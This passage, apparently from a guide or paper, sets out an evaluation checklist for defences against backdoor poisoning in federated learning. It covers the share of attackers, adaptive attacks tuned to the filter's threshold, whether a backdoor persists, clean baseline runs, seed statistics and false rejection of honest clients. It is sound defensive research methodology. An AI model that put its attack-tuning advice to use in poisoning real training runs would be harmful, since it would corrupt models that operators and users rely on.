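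3. Share of attackers. Test a realistic share and the highest share that the filter is supposed to tolerate. For phones, these might be 0.1% and 20%; for ten hospitals, one and four. Report how many malicious updates reached the server, since the share alone can mislead. With four malicious clients among 100 and ten selected at random, about 65% of rounds contain no attacker. An experiment that forces all four into every round is a much harder test.

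4. Attacks. Include a crude attack, a standard backdoor and an adaptive attack whose designer knows the filter's score and threshold. Tune every attack for each data set, and give the adaptive attacker about as much time for tuning as the filter's designers had. After the attack stops, continue with honest clients for at least 100 rounds to see whether the backdoor lasts. Twelve of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues examined omitted this last step. If the attack splits a trigger, test the pieces as well as the whole.

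5. A run without an attack. Train once with the filter and once with plain averaging, using the same clients and random seeds. The difference in accuracy is what the operator pays on every day when nobody attacks. Apply the trigger to the unattacked model too, for comparison.

6. Results. Give the attack success rate for every combination and every run, and put the worst one next to the average. Use more than five random seeds if possible. Even if all five runs favour the same method, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

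7. Honest clients removed. Count the rejections for each honest client, both with and without an attack, and measure the model's accuracy on that client's own data. An overall false positive rate would not show whether the errors fall repeatedly on the same few clients, as they did with FedMAST.
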